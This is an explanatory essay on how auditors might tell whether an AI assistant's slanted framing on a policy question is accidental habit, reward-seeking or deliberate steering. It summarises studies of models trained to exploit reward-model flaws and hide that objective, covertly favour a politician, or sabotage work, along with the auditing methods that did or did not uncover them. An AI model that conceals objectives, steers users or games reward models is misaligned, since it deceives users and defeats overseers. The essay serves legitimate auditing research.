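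Retraining was more reliable. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded answers made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing random answers had no effect. But a habit's strength can also vary by chance between training runs. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the habit on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. If a developer retrains once after removing data and the quota gap falls from two caveats to one, the drop may be due to chance.

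*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the examples most responsible for bad behaviour differed from model to model, so large developers that test a smaller model to save money may not find the examples that matter in the larger one. The cause may also be too widespread to remove. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues in which flattery was spread through so much of the preference data that filtering it out required removing much of the data. If preference data and example answers could each produce the gap alone, removing only one would leave the gap in place.

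### Reading rules and rater instructions

To learn whether someone chose the direction of a slant, an examiner can read the content rules, rater instructions, principles for AI judges and system prompts, and the records of who changed them and why. An instruction to "treat claims for abolition with caution" would be direct evidence that someone did. If a rule to qualify disputed forecasts is illustrated only with forecasts from abolitionists, the one-sidedness might be an accident, though someone could have picked those examples on purpose.

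A rule written after the gap appeared cannot have caused it. An earlier rule may have had no effect, because raters can misunderstand or ignore instructions. The developer could check this by having raters judge the same answers with and without the rule.

Finding no such instruction is weaker evidence than finding one, since people can give directions in unrecorded conversations and the company may have deleted or withheld records. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 60% of deliberate slants leave an explicit instruction, and 2% of accidental ones leave something that looks like one. An auditor who starts at a 10% probability of design, as in the earlier Bayes example, should move up to about 77% after finding such an instruction, but only down to about 4% after finding none.

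### Testing whether a model is trying to persuade

An assistant might slant its answers to change users' beliefs even if nobody told it to. Auditors can look for this by changing a detail that would matter to a persuader. For example, they could tell the assistant whether the user supports abolishing quotas. The table gives invented counts of the caveats in the assistant's arguments for abolition.

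| User | Fixed habit | Flattery | Steering against abolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abolition | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Undecided | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Opposes abolition | 3 | 5 | 1 |

An assistant that flatters users and one that steers them would both change their answers depending on who is asking, so such a change alone does little to show which is happening. Flattery should match the user's opinion, while steering should be strongest where it could change the user's mind. Even this difference could mislead, because a skilful persuader might first agree with supporters to gain their trust.

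A model can also learn to treat audiences differently without having a goal of persuading anyone. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. Training on examples of the behaviour, or on documents describing it, was enough to teach it.

Auditors could vary the stakes by telling the assistant that the argument is for a school exercise or for a minister about to make a decision. If the assistant had the goal of preventing abolition, the gap might be wider for the minister. But developers often train assistants to be more careful when mistakes could do more harm. If the training examples of careful answers mostly concerned abolition, ordinary caution would widen the gap too.

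A more specific test would vary the assistant's chance of influencing a decision while keeping the decision's importance constant. For example, the assistant could write for a legislator before a vote on quotas and again just after it. A slant that disappears after the vote would be consistent with steering, but people also write differently about past and future decisions, since forecasts need more caveats than descriptions of what happened. The assistant might also recognise the test and change its behaviour in response.

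Another sign of steering would be a slant that returns in a different form after a correction. Suppose the developer removes the extra caveats, and the assistant starts putting its weakest argument for abolition first. A model trying to prevent abolition might do this, but so might one trained with a reward model that still scores the abolition side too low in some other way. Penalising one feature can change others, as Lamparth and colleagues found with answer length. The caveats could also return if the developer reused old answers as training data.

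Controls can reduce these errors. Lamerton and Roger trained models to covertly favour one politician under narrow conditions in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). When they repeated an audit with four other politicians' names, the trained model stood out for the right politician on three of four measures. But the audit's prompts could also make untrained models seem loyal. The smallest one seemed loyal in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its trained version.

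*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why attributing goals to language models is harder than attributing them to animals. We know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, and can observe what they do to get it. A chat assistant acts only by producing text. If it contradicts itself, there may be no other action that shows which statement it believes.

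*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors know, no experiment has established that a deceptive objective is the model's own rather than one supplied from outside. Auditors checking for a slant may not need to settle this, because a model that tries to change users' beliefs is steering them regardless of where that aim came from. The aim's origin does matter for deciding who is responsible.

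### A model trained to satisfy reward models

Researchers can measure how well an audit finds hidden aims by testing it on a model whose aim they already know. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then taught it to exploit many of them and to hide its objective.

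Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. The successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's internal states and prompted it in unusual ways. One method was to have the model write the user's next message, since its training to conceal the objective had focused on its own replies. This revealed information about the quirks in 1.2% of samples. Having the model continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%.

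In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. Before the model was trained to resist questioning, it would explain that flaws in reward models had caused its strange habits. Afterwards it almost never did, and both unusual prompting methods failed. But the researchers did find an internal feature that was active when the model showed any of several quirks, such as recommending films or adding unnecessary decimal places.

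### When an accident becomes an aim

The model's training also shows how an accidental preference could become part of a model's aim. If a reward model accidentally gives extra points for caveats about abolition, an assistant could learn a habit of adding them. It could also learn to seek high scores, and add the caveats because it has learned that they raise the score. The direction of the slant would be accidental in both cases, but in the second the model would produce the slant in pursuit of a goal.

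A slant that came from seeking high scores would be neither a mere habit nor goal-directed steering as defined here, since the goal would not be to turn users against abolition. It might also respond to correction differently from a habit. If the assistant learned that the reward model now penalised caveats, a habit of adding them would persist, at least for a while, but a model seeking high scores would drop them and might exploit another flaw in the reward model.

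In one of the replication's two tests for such an aim, Sheshadri and colleagues left five quirks out of the preference training. Training on the other quirks still made the model exploit these five more often. That suggests the model learned something broader than a list of separate habits, but it had already read about the five quirks in the documents.

The researchers also gave the model news articles that described a new quirk and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. If the model had specifically learned to please reward models, it should exploit the quirk more often when the article attributed it to them. The gap between the two cases grew only slightly over training in the Llama model, with largely overlapping uncertainty ranges, but grew by 11 percentage points in a model built on Claude Haiku. The evidence for a general aim is therefore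 weaker in the Llama model.

In both cases, researchers deliberately taught the model about reward models and rewarded it for exploiting their flaws. The experiments show that a model can behave this way, but they don't show that ordinary preference training causes it to. A commercial assistant that agrees with users' mistakes might have learned only to agree with users, without learning anything about reward models.

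### Later audits

Human audits are expensive, and auditors cannot repeat one once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found seven of the ten behaviours implanted in test models.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent questions each model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time using a tool that had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text.

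One hidden behaviour, expressing scepticism about regulating AI when discussing specific legislation, was close to a framing tilt. In one version, the agent identified it in only one of 16 attempts using ordinary conversation, compared with eight using a tool that displayed features of the model's internal state and 15 using the best prompting tools. Success also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. Across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing.

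Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely. An accidental slant could therefore be harder for an agent to identify, although the model might be easier to examine if nobody trained it to hide the slant.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a human auditor working with an automated agent. The auditor correctly identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work and two it had not. The agent's average scores and summary revealed only one saboteur, because evidence of the other two was lost among thousands of conversations. The auditor found those two by reading the most suspicious conversations. The two harmless models also raised some red flags.

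To detect slanted framing, auditors still need averages over matched pairs, calculated separately by topic. One extra caveat is weak evidence of a slant, whereas a single conversation in which an assistant deletes a company's files can be incriminating.

In Lamerton and Roger's study, auditors using a fixed set of prompts never detected the model's loyalty to a politician unless they already knew which politician it favoured. Even then, no method succeeded more than 17% of the time. Checking the training data worked better. A language model rated random samples and flagged harmful examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though less precisely as that share fell. Subtle framing would probably be harder to detect this way because each training example could look reasonable on its own.

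### What outsiders can test

Most evidence about the cause of a slant is available only to the developer, unless it has published both its data and its saved copies of the model.

| Test | Closed commercial assistant | Model with published training records |
|---|---|---|
| Score matched answers | Developer only | Anyone, if the reward signals are public |
| Compare saved copies | Developer only | Anyone |
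| Remove data and retrain | Developer only | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Read rules and instructions | Outsiders can read only what the developer publishes | Outsiders still need any private instructions |
| Vary audience, stakes or influence | Anyone | Anyone |
| Look for a slant's return after correction | Outsiders can compare releases but need records of the correction | Anyone, if the records cover the correction |

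Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they considered it the only recent, competitive open model family with the data, training software and saved copies they needed. Findings from OLMo can show how a slant may arise, but a slant in another company's assistant may have a different cause.

A company could allow outside checks without publishing everything. An independent examiner could submit matched answers to the company's reward model and receive only the scores, which would be enough to measure how much a caveat changes the score on each side. The examiner could also choose training data to remove, and the company could retrain the model without it. As a control, the company would retrain the model with the same amount of data removed at random.
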